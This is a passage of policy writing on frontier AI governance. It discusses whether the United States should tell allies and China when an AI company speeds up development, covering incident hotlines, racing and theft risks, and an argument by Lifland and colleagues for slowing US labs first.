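Viruses and cyberattacks cross borders, and people anywhere can use a model once it is on sale. A country that learned of the company's speed-up only from the news would have less time to prepare than the United States. Allies could receive the expected dates for biological and cyber thresholds without learning which company had sent the notice.

Sharing with China is harder. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a US–China hotline for reporting incidents, but it would have the same limit as the incident-reporting laws. Telling China that an American company had doubled its pace might prompt it to race faster or try harder to steal the model. Saying nothing is also risky, because Chinese officials might hear a rumour and assume something worse.

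Lifland argues that keeping the risk very low would require years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States doesn't have to wait for an agreement, because slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and less to steal. On that view, a domestic notice could come first, and the two governments could later agree to exchange a much shorter version. That version might contain only a warning that new biological or cyber dangers could arrive within a stated number of months, without naming any company, method or model.
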